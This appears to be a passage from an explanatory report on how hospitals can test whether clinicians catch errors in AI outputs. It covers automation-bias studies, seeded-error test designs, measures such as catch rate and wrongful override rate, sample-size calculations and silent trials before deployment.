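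A crossover design avoids this by having the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without AI, in separate sessions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists and trainees looked for bulging arteries in two sets of brain scans. In each session they read one set with AI and the other without. The sessions were at least four weeks apart. The researchers did not tell the readers how the study worked or what mix of cases it contained. This design needs fewer people because it compares each reader's own results with and without AI.

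The weakness of having clinicians read the same cases with and without AI is that they may remember them. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found that the gap between sessions in such studies ranged from a few hours to two months. It cites a recommendation of at least two weeks, but notes that people can remember difficult cases for much longer, and that their diagnostic standards may shift if the gap is very long. The order of the sessions also matters. The three radiologists in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* read all 180 chest X-rays with computer marks first and without them later, while Rosbach and colleagues' participants worked without AI first. Both orders mix the effect of practice with the effect of the AI.

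The same person can also give different estimates for the same case. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, but the AI's estimate and the participant's later one were both on the wrong side. Someone who said 24% in the first session and 26% in the second could meet that definition without being influenced by the AI. Having participants read some cases unaided a second time would show how often this happens by chance.

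The third option is to give different conditions to separate groups. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory is not a problem, but the test needs more people and cannot show who changed a right answer. The result also depends on what the comparison group gets. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, gave 44 doctors the same six cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for one group and none did for the other, so both groups had AI. If doctors scored 85% with right advice, 75% with no advice and 65% with wrong advice, this design would show a 20-point gap, but only 10 points would be harm from the wrong advice, and the other 10 would be the missed benefit of right advice.

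A hospital can get most of what it needs by rotating three versions of each case among three groups of staff:

| | Cases 1–6 | Cases 7–12 | Cases 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No AI | Right output | Wrong output |
| Group B | Right output | Wrong output | No AI |
| Group C | Wrong output | No AI | Right output |

Every case appears in all three conditions, every clinician works in all three, and nobody sees a case twice. The cases without AI should form their own block, and the order of the blocks should vary. Half of the AI outputs in this design are wrong, but adding 24 cases with correct outputs reduces the share to six in 36, or 17%. The rotation cannot show whether an individual clinician changes their mind after seeing the AI output, but a smaller before-and-after test can measure this if the hospital wants it.

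### The measures and how to calculate them

Suppose 20 clinicians each review 36 outputs, six of them wrong, and give their own answer before they see each one. Together they review 120 wrong outputs and 600 right ones. These are the results for the wrong outputs:

| Own answer | Final answer | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 78 | The clinician kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | The clinician gave up a right answer: over-reliance |
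| Wrong | Right | 6 | The clinician found the right answer on a second look |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | The clinician was wrong with or without the output |

Of the 600 right outputs, the clinicians changed 12 to something wrong. Four measures follow:

catch rate = wrong outputs corrected / wrong outputs reviewed = 84/120 = 70%

wrongful override rate = right outputs changed to something wrong / right outputs reviewed = 12/600 = 2%

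right-to-wrong switch rate = right answers given up / right answers held before a wrong output = 24/102 = 24%

extra errors from wrong advice = error rate with wrong output − error rate on the same cases without AI = 30% − 15% = 15 percentage points

The clinicians let 36 wrong outputs through, but only 24 were over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that would count all 36 as over-reliance, because it is based only on whether the final decision matched wrong advice. The extra-error figure is 18 in 120, lower than the 24 in 120 for over-reliance, because it subtracts the six cases that clinicians corrected on a second look. In a crossover or a comparison of groups, the unaided error rate comes from the session or group without AI.

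Published studies often use different names. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines "relative self-reliance" as the share of right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, which is 78/102, or 76%, in the example. Its counterpart, "relative AI reliance", is the share of wrong answers that people correct by taking right advice from the AI. A low value means under-reliance.

A published rate of over-reliance depends on which readings are included in the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 harmful changes out of all 560 readings with AI. A harmful change was impossible in most of those readings, because the AI was right or the participant's first answer was already wrong. If, for illustration, 140 of the 560 readings had combined a right first answer with wrong AI advice, the switch rate would have been 27%.

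For numerical outputs, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − initial estimate)/(advice − initial estimate). A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), such measures describe how much people rely on advice, but it is harder to measure whether they should have relied on it. A safety tester also needs to know whether the estimate crossed a threshold that alters treatment.

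The catch rate and the wrongful override rate can then go into the formula for errors after review. At a real error rate of 5%, the example gives 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 3.4%, or 34 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 50 without review. The raw error rate in the test, 48 out of 720 or 6.7%, would be misleading because the tester made 17% of the outputs wrong, well above the real rate of 5%.

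### Why trust scores and agreement rates are not enough

A trust questionnaire is much cheaper than a seeded-error test, but it can miss over-reliance because people may accept wrong outputs even when they trust them less. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital that had measured only trust would have concluded that staff could tell good advice from bad, and would have missed the 374 errors they accepted. Confidence can be just as misleading, since many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were highly confident after missing a defect. Seeing how earlier rounds had turned out did not correct this.

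Agreement rates are easy to extract from software logs, but they don't separate good decisions from bad ones. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, two reviewers can each agree with it 97% of the time and still leave very different numbers of errors. The first corrects 30 wrong outputs and leaves every right one alone, so 20 errors remain. The second accepts all 50 wrong outputs and changes 30 right ones to wrong ones, so 80 remain. The switch fraction, which is how often people who disagree with the AI change their answer to match it, has the same defect because it counts changes for the better and for the worse alike.

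Average accuracy can hide the harm done by wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the accuracy of 223 dermatologists rose by about one percentage point overall after they saw AI advice. It rose by three points when the advice was right but fell by seven when the advice was wrong.

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that research on clinical AI depends too heavily on measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, for four reasons. Clinicians often accept only part of a recommendation, so counting acceptances and rejections loses information. The AI may play a different role in a study than on a ward, where an alert might appear after the doctor has already entered the order. The AI's task may be only a small part of what the clinician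 is trying to achieve, so a wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test that helps the patient. Finally, the AI may be useful in ways nobody planned, for instance when a doctor uses its explanation to talk to a patient.

A hospital should change how it runs its test to address the first three objections. Pharmacists should hand in a corrected list rather than click "accept" or "reject", and the tester should score each medicine on it. The AI's output should appear when and where it will appear on the ward. For a diagnostic tool, the tester should score both the diagnosis and what the clinician would do next, since a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis but orders the right scan may have done little harm. This test takes more work, and scoring it requires more judgement.

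The fourth objection is a fair criticism of studies that try to establish whether AI is worth having, but it has less force against a safety test. If the hospital's case for using the model is that pharmacists will catch its errors, the hospital needs to know how often they do, and a benefit elsewhere doesn't make up for a missing blood thinner. Sivaraman and colleagues also want researchers to keep using reliance measures, but in more realistic experiments.

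### When the test contains too many errors

Experiments usually make the AI wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Choudhury and colleagues made 11 of 21 recommendations wrong, and the Lahore trial planted errors in three of six. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment that began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, after which 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, used a simulated AI that was wrong 14% of the time, which is closer to ordinary use.

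Researchers fill tests with errors to save time, but this probably makes reviewers more alert than they would be at work. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) asked people to fly a simulated aircraft while watching automated displays. Participants became worse at monitoring as the system became more reliable and as they gained experience with it. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that alertness can fade within a single task. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but reviewers may hardly have time to become less alert in a test where every second output is wrong.

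Frequent errors may also inflate the wrongful override rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to decide when the signs of trouble are strong enough to act on. A reviewer who expects errors will act on weaker evidence, catching more wrong outputs but overriding more correct ones. This is another reason to report the two rates together.

The best clinical evidence on how rarity affects detection concerns rare disease rather than rare AI errors. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half contained cancer,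 they missed 12%. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. The two settings differed in other ways, but the extra misses occurred where the radiologists believed real patients were at stake, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain them. Kunar also cites laboratory work in which wrong computer marks did more damage when the targets were rare.

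Nobody has a reliable factor for converting the share of errors clinicians catch when 30% of the AI's outputs are wrong into the share they would catch when 3% are wrong. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation based on data about human reliance on AI, predicts that reliance rises by only about eight percentage points as accuracy goes from 50% to 90%. But this result is simulated, and it doesn't cover the higher accuracy of many products in use.

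The most direct solution is to add correct outputs until errors are as rare as in practice, but this takes much more reviewing time. If a pharmacist spends four minutes on each draft, seeing six errors takes 80 minutes at a 30% error rate, eight hours at 5% and 40 hours at 1%. The errors should also be spread unpredictably throughout the session. In a 1993 NASA experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people monitored an automated system in a flight simulator. They detected its failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high, so a test that bunches its errors together may make reviewers more alert than they would be in practice.

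A cheaper approach is to show each clinician a long run of correct outputs followed by a single wrong one, as Bailey and Scerbo did to measure detection of a single failure. This comes closest to the situation hospitals worry about, but each clinician provides only one observation. Alternatively, the hospital can randomise staff to sessions with 5% or 30% errors and measure how far the catch rate drops, which would at least give it a local estimate of the correction.

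Evans and colleagues' method, which slowly adds test cases to live work, is the most realistic but also needs the most safeguards. The radiologists had consented to take part, the test cases carried fictitious names, and the system told radiologists that a case was a test if they tried to file a final abnormal report. A hospital that seeded AI errors this way would have to use invented patients, so that a missed error could not affect a real one. Regular seeding may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a screening method that inserted extra cases with known tumours. In the first of two experiments, the method changed how readily people reported a tumour, but neither experiment showed convincingly that people became better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

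If a hospital can run only a test with frequent errors, it should treat the catch rate as a probable upper limit for the ward, where errors are rarer. A team that misses the target when a third of the outputs are wrong will probably miss it on the ward too, but meeting the target in the test does not show that the team can meet it there.

### How many clinicians and how many errors

In the worked example, the clinicians caught 84 of 120 wrong outputs, or 70%. Suppose the hospital's target was 80%. The usual formula for a 95% interval around a proportion *p* from *n* observations is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 62% to 78%. The target lies outside the interval, so the hospital might conclude that its clinicians have failed.

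That formula assumes 120 independent observations. But they came from only 20 people, and a careful clinician tends to catch most errors while a hurried one misses several. The intraclass correlation, ρ, expresses how alike the results from one person are, from 0 for no more alike than results from different people to 1 for identical. With *m* errors per clinician, it gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the information in the data:

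design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 120 observations give as much information as 60 independent ones. The interval widens to about 58% to 82%. It now includes the target, so the result is inconclusive. The whole interval would have to lie above 80% to show that the clinicians meet the target, which means they would have to catch roughly 90% of the errors.

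The hospital will not know ρ in advance, so it should estimate it from a pilot or try several values. With so few people, even the wider interval is slightly too narrow. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with 20 trainees, addressed the same problem by grouping answers by person and applying a small-sample correction.

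Adding clinicians narrows the interval much more than showing each clinician more errors. With ρ at 0.2, 20 clinicians can never provide more information than 100 independent observations, however many errors they see, so the interval around 70% can never be narrower than about 61% to 79%. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 108 clinicians with six errors each.

Testing more clinicians in shorter sessions gives a more precise estimate for the same total hours. At a realistic 5% error rate, 20 clinicians who see six errors each must review 120 drafts apiece, which takes 160 hours in total. If 120 clinicians each review 20 drafts containing one error, the total is still 160 hours. Each clinician then contributes only one observation, so the design effect is 1 and the interval returns to 62% to 78%. Few hospitals have 120 pharmacists to spare, so several hospitals using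 the same model would have to share the test.

The choice of errors also limits the result. If all 20 clinicians see the same six wrong drafts, the interval describes how other clinicians would do on those six drafts, not on other mistakes the model might make. One unusually obvious error could raise the catch rate by several points. The rotated design is better because it spreads the 120 observations over 18 different errors, but that is still few if the hospital wants separate catch rates for omissions, stopped medicines and wrong doses.

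A small test can still expose a serious failure. If the 20 clinicians had caught only 48 of the 120 errors, or 40%, the interval would have run from about 28% to 52% even with a design effect of 2. The hospital would then know, without recruiting more clinicians, that review fell far short of the target.

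## What happens when clinicians receive wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that wrong advice can badly mislead even specialists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

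When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. In the 12 cases where it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without AI suggestions, so the fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones.

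*Automation bias in action* (2026), an eye-tracking study, compares omission errors with and without AI. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations both with AI prompts and unaided. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, on the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and a test set deliberately filled with AI errors. But the same readers did better alone, so the AI made their performance on these cancers worse rather than merely failing to improve it.

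### A trial with doctors trained in AI

In the Lahore trial of ChatGPT advice, which Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, use conventional reference sources, or do both. The researchers offered half of the doctors ChatGPT's original recommendations and offered the other half a set in which they had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

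Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. According to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3%.

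The raw gap between those scores is 11.6 points. The trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model and not from subtracting one average from the other. Subtracting 14 from 84.9 gives 70.9%, a score that neither group recorded. The main result is also easy to confuse with the raw gap of 14.4 points in the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct (90.5% against 76.1%). The adjusted gap on that measure was 18.3 points.

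These figures average over six cases, but the AI advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the cases with errors by about 23 points before adjustment, or 28 after. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the flawed advice.

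Both groups in the Lahore trial had AI, so the trial alone cannot show how much of the gap between them was harm from wrong advice and how much was the missed benefit of good advice. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, gave 50 doctors complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If access to good advice raises scores by only about two points, most of the gap in Lahore was harm. The comparison is loose because the Lahore doctors were offered finished recommendations, which may help more when they are right than a chatbot the doctor has to query.

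The trial also provides little evidence about the value of training, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial does show that doctors can complete 20 hours of AI training and still do clearly worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, even when they are free to ignore it.

### Whether this is a bias towards machines

In a response to the Lahore trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people regardless of its source. On this view, a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter could mislead a doctor in the same way, and the trial's result does not necessarily show that doctors defer to AI more than to other sources.

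The trial did not measure how much doctors would have relied on the same advice from a person. A researcher could test this by giving other doctors the same wrong recommendations and attributing them to a colleague. Suppose doctors score 75% with no advice and 60% with wrong advice from an AI. If they also score 60% when the advice seems to come from a colleague, the wrong advice accounts for the whole 15-point drop, whoever seems to have given it. If they score 68%, wrong advice from either source lowers scores by seven points, and believing it came from an AI lowers them by another eight.

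*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already compared AI with a colleague as the stated source of advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight cases with advice written by human experts, which was wrong in two of the cases. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI system, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

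Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it.

This is good evidence for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's reading, but it doesn't settle the matter. The estimates are imprecise enough that the radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis could have been up to about twice as high under one label as under the other. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from AI. So the label may matter in some conditions. Swapping labels on a short written opinion also doesn't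 test the effects of a chatbot's distinctive features, such as long, fluent answers on demand.

For a hospital measuring its catch rate, it hardly matters whether clinicians defer to AI in particular or to any confident advice. An uncorrected error in a draft is just as dangerous if the pharmacist would have believed a colleague too. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because if doctors defer to any confident advice, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will not address the cause. A second doctor who sees the first one's AI-influenced opinion may repeat the mistake.

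Label experiments also don't capture differences in exposure. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software may show its answer first. It can also do so for every patient. Even if one wrong opinion from a machine does no more damage than one from a person, a faulty system can give many more of them.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

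*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians come to recognise a faulty AI as patients fail to respond in the way it predicted. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the classification was meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

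In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever label the AI gave them. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, so their average rating for the second group was nearly right, but they had still withheld a useful drug from 44% of those patients.

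The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. They treated more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so more of those patients recovered. At the programmed rates, about 65% of them would have recovered, against 48% of the others. A physician who noticed only this difference would have mistaken the effect of following the AI for proof that it was accurate. Detecting the error required comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. A real system that influences treatment could make its own errors hard to detect in the same way.

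That excuse did not apply in the second experiment, which involved 118 other physicians. This time 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect and both groups fared equally well. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero for both. On average, each physician had left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and seen most of them recover.

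Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians' deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the classification was untested, and work in a profession that teaches people to follow established protocols. These reasons explain their treatment decisions well, but are a weaker defence of their final ratings, for which they were asked what they had seen happen.

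The experiments had no group without labels, and people often think a useless treatment works when most patients get better anyway. In the second experiment, therefore, only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients can be attributed to the AI, not the whole error. An earlier version by the same team, with lay participants and no explicit claim that an AI had made the classification, produced the same pattern. This again suggests that people can be misled by labels without believing that an AI produced them.

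Feedback after every case also did not stop participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues from accepting wrong AI recommendations. Of the 68 participants, 59 were nurses. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong, and 28 participants accepted it. Across all 11 wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate was 50%. The later cases may have been more deceptive, so this does not show that participants got worse at spotting errors, but there is no sign that repeated correction made them hard to fool.

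### Clinicians who hardly use the advice

Other clinicians rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and it was wrong in 5 of the 24 cases. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, but took the AI's advice only 10% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right.

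The dermatologists resisted the AI but still reviewed its outputs poorly. By the study's counts, their final answer was right for only 44% of the AI's wrong outputs and wrong for 30% of its right ones. Their final accuracy was 65%, compared with 79% for the AI alone. The scoring was strict, because it counted undecided answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. Over-reliance explains few of the 625 AI errors that the dermatologists failed to correct, because they had already misjudged 543 of those cases before they saw the AI's answer.

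The table compares results on cases where the AI was wrong. The figures for Gaube and colleagues are calculated from the shares of physicians who got both, one or neither of their two misleading cases right.

| Study | When the AI's answer appeared | Right without AI on these cases | Right with the wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | With the mammogram | Not measured | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
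| Gaube and colleagues | With the X-ray | Not measured | 50% of radiologists' diagnoses, 38% of other physicians' |
| *Automation bias in action* | With the mammogram | 71% | 39% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | With the written case | Not measured | 50% rejected |
| Küper and colleagues | After the clinician's own answer | 51% | 44% |

The scores in the last column look fairly uniform, but they don't show how susceptible each group was to wrong advice. In the two studies with an unaided comparison, wrong output lowered breast-screening readers' scores by 32 points and dermatologists' scores by seven. The dermatologists scored low much more because the images were hard than because the advice was bad.

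The difference between 32 and seven may be partly because the dermatologists had committed themselves before the AI could influence them. But the two studies also differ in specialty, type of error and scoring, and a fair test of whether that timing matters would have to hold these constant.

### Experience

More experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice less often. When the AI advice on mammograms was wrong, very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many right as inexperienced ones. Radiologists also resisted wrong advice on chest X-rays better than physicians from other specialties. But very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong advice wrong, so a hospital cannot treat seniority as a safeguard.

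More experienced clinicians also seem to rely less on correct advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology staff gave the AI's estimates an average weight of 0.51, which fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience relied less on both correct and incorrect advice. AI support raised accuracy by about one percentage point both for dermatologists with up to five years' experience and for those with more. Senior reviewers may therefore catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its good advice.

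The most alarming result about trainees rests on very little data. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to assess the records of four real children for signs of autism, two with AI support and two without. When the AI was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The result fits the pattern in mammography, but four decisions are too few to show that trainees cannot resist wrong advice.

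Researchers have also looked for individuals who are especially easy to mislead. Gaube and colleagues call a physician "susceptible" if he or she gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, which was true of 28% of the radiologists. Another 28% were right every time. These figures are weak evidence of two types of doctor, because each radiologist saw only two misleading cases. If every radiologist had the same even chance of going wrong on each case, about 25% would be wrong both times and 25% would be right both times. A hospital that wanted to know which of its reviewers needed help would have to show each of them many more errors. None of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible.

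### Time pressure

There is little evidence that time pressure makes clinicians accept more wrong AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of their images. Participants dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 readings, both with and without the countdown. When they did so under time pressure, however, their estimates ended up further from the truth, by 28 percentage points instead of 19. Under time pressure, they also moved slightly more towards the AI's advice overall (0.54 against 0.48). With only 19 harmful changes in each condition, the larger errors could be partly due to chance.

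The countdown also raised readers' average error less with the AI (from 11.7 to 12.2 percentage points) than without it (from 13.6 to 15.3). The AI may therefore be most useful to hurried readers on average and also most dangerous to them when it is badly wrong.

In the same data, the AI brought participants' estimates closer to the truth overall but did not improve decisions at the 25% threshold for genetic testing. Participants moved their estimates across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes made the decision worse.

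In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 51% of wrong recommendations, and participants with no limit accepted 49%. The two groups saw different cases, so the similar rates are weak evidence about the effect of time pressure. More importantly, neither experiment reproduced the pressure of a ward. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are short of time because they have too many cases, not because each case has a time limit. A pharmacist with 40 drafts waiting can skip the drug chart, and an experiment with a countdown on a single image can't measure how often that happens.

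### The task and the explanation

Wrong advice does more damage when it is hard to check. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes that this is one reason AI has helped doctors find polyps and breast cancers in large trials but did not help them reason through complex cases. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. No study in the review tested the idea directly.

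The X-ray experiment gives this explanation some support. Physicians did worse with wrong advice on all eight cases, but the gap was large on two where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers often overlook. A physician who did not know to look there had nothing to check the advice against. The mammography experiments also fit. A suggested BI-RADS category does not show the reader where to look, and when the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader has no marked area to inspect.

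The experiments give little reason to be confident that explanations help, although they should if the problem is that AI advice is hard to check. Rosbach and colleagues showed participants which cells the AI had detected and example images illustrating its reasoning. Participants relied less on the AI when its estimates were poor, but they still moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The autism software underlined each sentence that had contributed to its suggestion and named the diagnostic criterion behind it. All four trainee decisions still followed the wrong suggestion.

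Neither study had a version without explanations, so participants might have done even worse without them. The X-ray follow-up compared advice with and without annotations on the image, but all of its advice was correct, so it can only show whether explanations help physicians accept good advice. A safety test also has to measure whether explanations help physicians reject bad advice, because explanations that make every recommendation more persuasive could lead physicians to accept more of both.

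### What written cases leave out

All of these experiments used written cases, stored images or old records, and no patient was at risk. Some features of this setting probably make clinicians look worse than they are. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, ask the nurse what happened overnight or repeat a blood test, and a wrong recommendation may be obvious at the bedside. Vinas and colleagues deliberately removed all such checks. Gaube and colleagues suspect that physicians working online may have read the X-rays less carefully than they would at work.

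Other features of these studies make reviewers look better than they would in practice. The AI was wrong far more often than in ordinary use, and no participant had a year's experience with it. Participants handled one case at a time, without phone calls or a queue of patients.

These influences have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger. A hospital therefore cannot use the 50% from the nurses' study or the 20% from inexperienced radiologists in the formula for errors after review. Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold in practice, because both sides were measured in the same artificial setting. A hospital can reasonably expect junior staff to miss more errors than senior staff, and reviewers to overlook problems the AI has failed to flag.

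The written cases in these experiments also ended once the clinician gave an answer. On a ward, a reviewer who spots an error still has to change the order, tell the nurse and make sure nobody acts on the earlier version.

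## Rehearsing the real workflow before going live

A seeded-error test at a quiet desk doesn't show whether a corrected medicines list on a busy ward will reach everyone who acts on it. A hospital can find out in stages, starting with a silent trial, which hides the model's output from staff. Usability tests then check whether staff can operate the software. Next, in a workflow simulation, staff rehearse the real task with realistic staffing, screens, time limits and interruptions, but no risk to patients. Finally, the hospital uses the model with real patients on a small scale, under close supervision. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends much the same order.

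| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Whether the system is accurate on local patients and its output arrives in time | What staff will do with the output |
| Usability test | Whether staff can find, understand and change the output | Whether they will notice that it is wrong |
| Workflow simulation | Whether staff catch errors and carry corrections through under realistic pressure | How often they will do so over months of routine use |
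| Supervised start | Whether the arrangement works with real patients and normal staffing | Whether it prevents rare harms, and whether staff stay alert |

The stages can overlap, but the hospital should have the silent trial's results before it writes the simulation, because they show which errors the model makes on the hospital's own patients.

### What a silent trial can find

Silent trials can expose faults that a test on stored cases misses. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. It scored 0.90 on stored images, but in a silent trial with 523 kidneys it scored 0.50, no better than chance, and flagged every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the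 score to 0.85, whereas adjusting for the patients' age and which kidney was affected, the differences the team first suspected, barely helped. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

Other drops in accuracy are harder to fix. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged events that are real with the share of real events that the system flags. The system scored 0.92 for current side effects on 263 stored notes, but 0.72 during three months of silent running on 884 new notes. The later score also covered labels for the cause of each event and the doctor's certainty about it, but the system had scored at least 0.92 on those labels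 too, so the drop is probably real. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to changes in patients, note templates and writing style.

A silent trial also shows whether the output arrives. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) built software for running silent trials in pathology and used it at three institutions. The software can measure how many eligible cases the AI system picks up, how many runs fail and how long results take. These figures can matter as much as accuracy. If a model produces drafts for 900 of 1,000 discharges, gets 95% of them right and delivers a tenth of the correct ones after the patient has left, only about 770 of the 1,000 patients have a correct draft in time, even though the drafts are 95% accurate.

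To measure accuracy, the hospital needs to know the right answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 silent trials and found that most reported technical measures of accuracy, while far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true. If a hospital treats its pharmacists' existing lists as correct, it will mark the model wrong for including a medicine that the pharmacist forgot and right for repeating the pharmacist's mistake. Independent experts should check a sample of both the pharmacists' and the model's lists. This also shows how often pharmacists make mistakes without the model, which the hospital needs to know to measure over-reliance.

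According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), hospitals have no formal guidelines for silent trials, although a research collaboration called Project CANAIRI is developing some.

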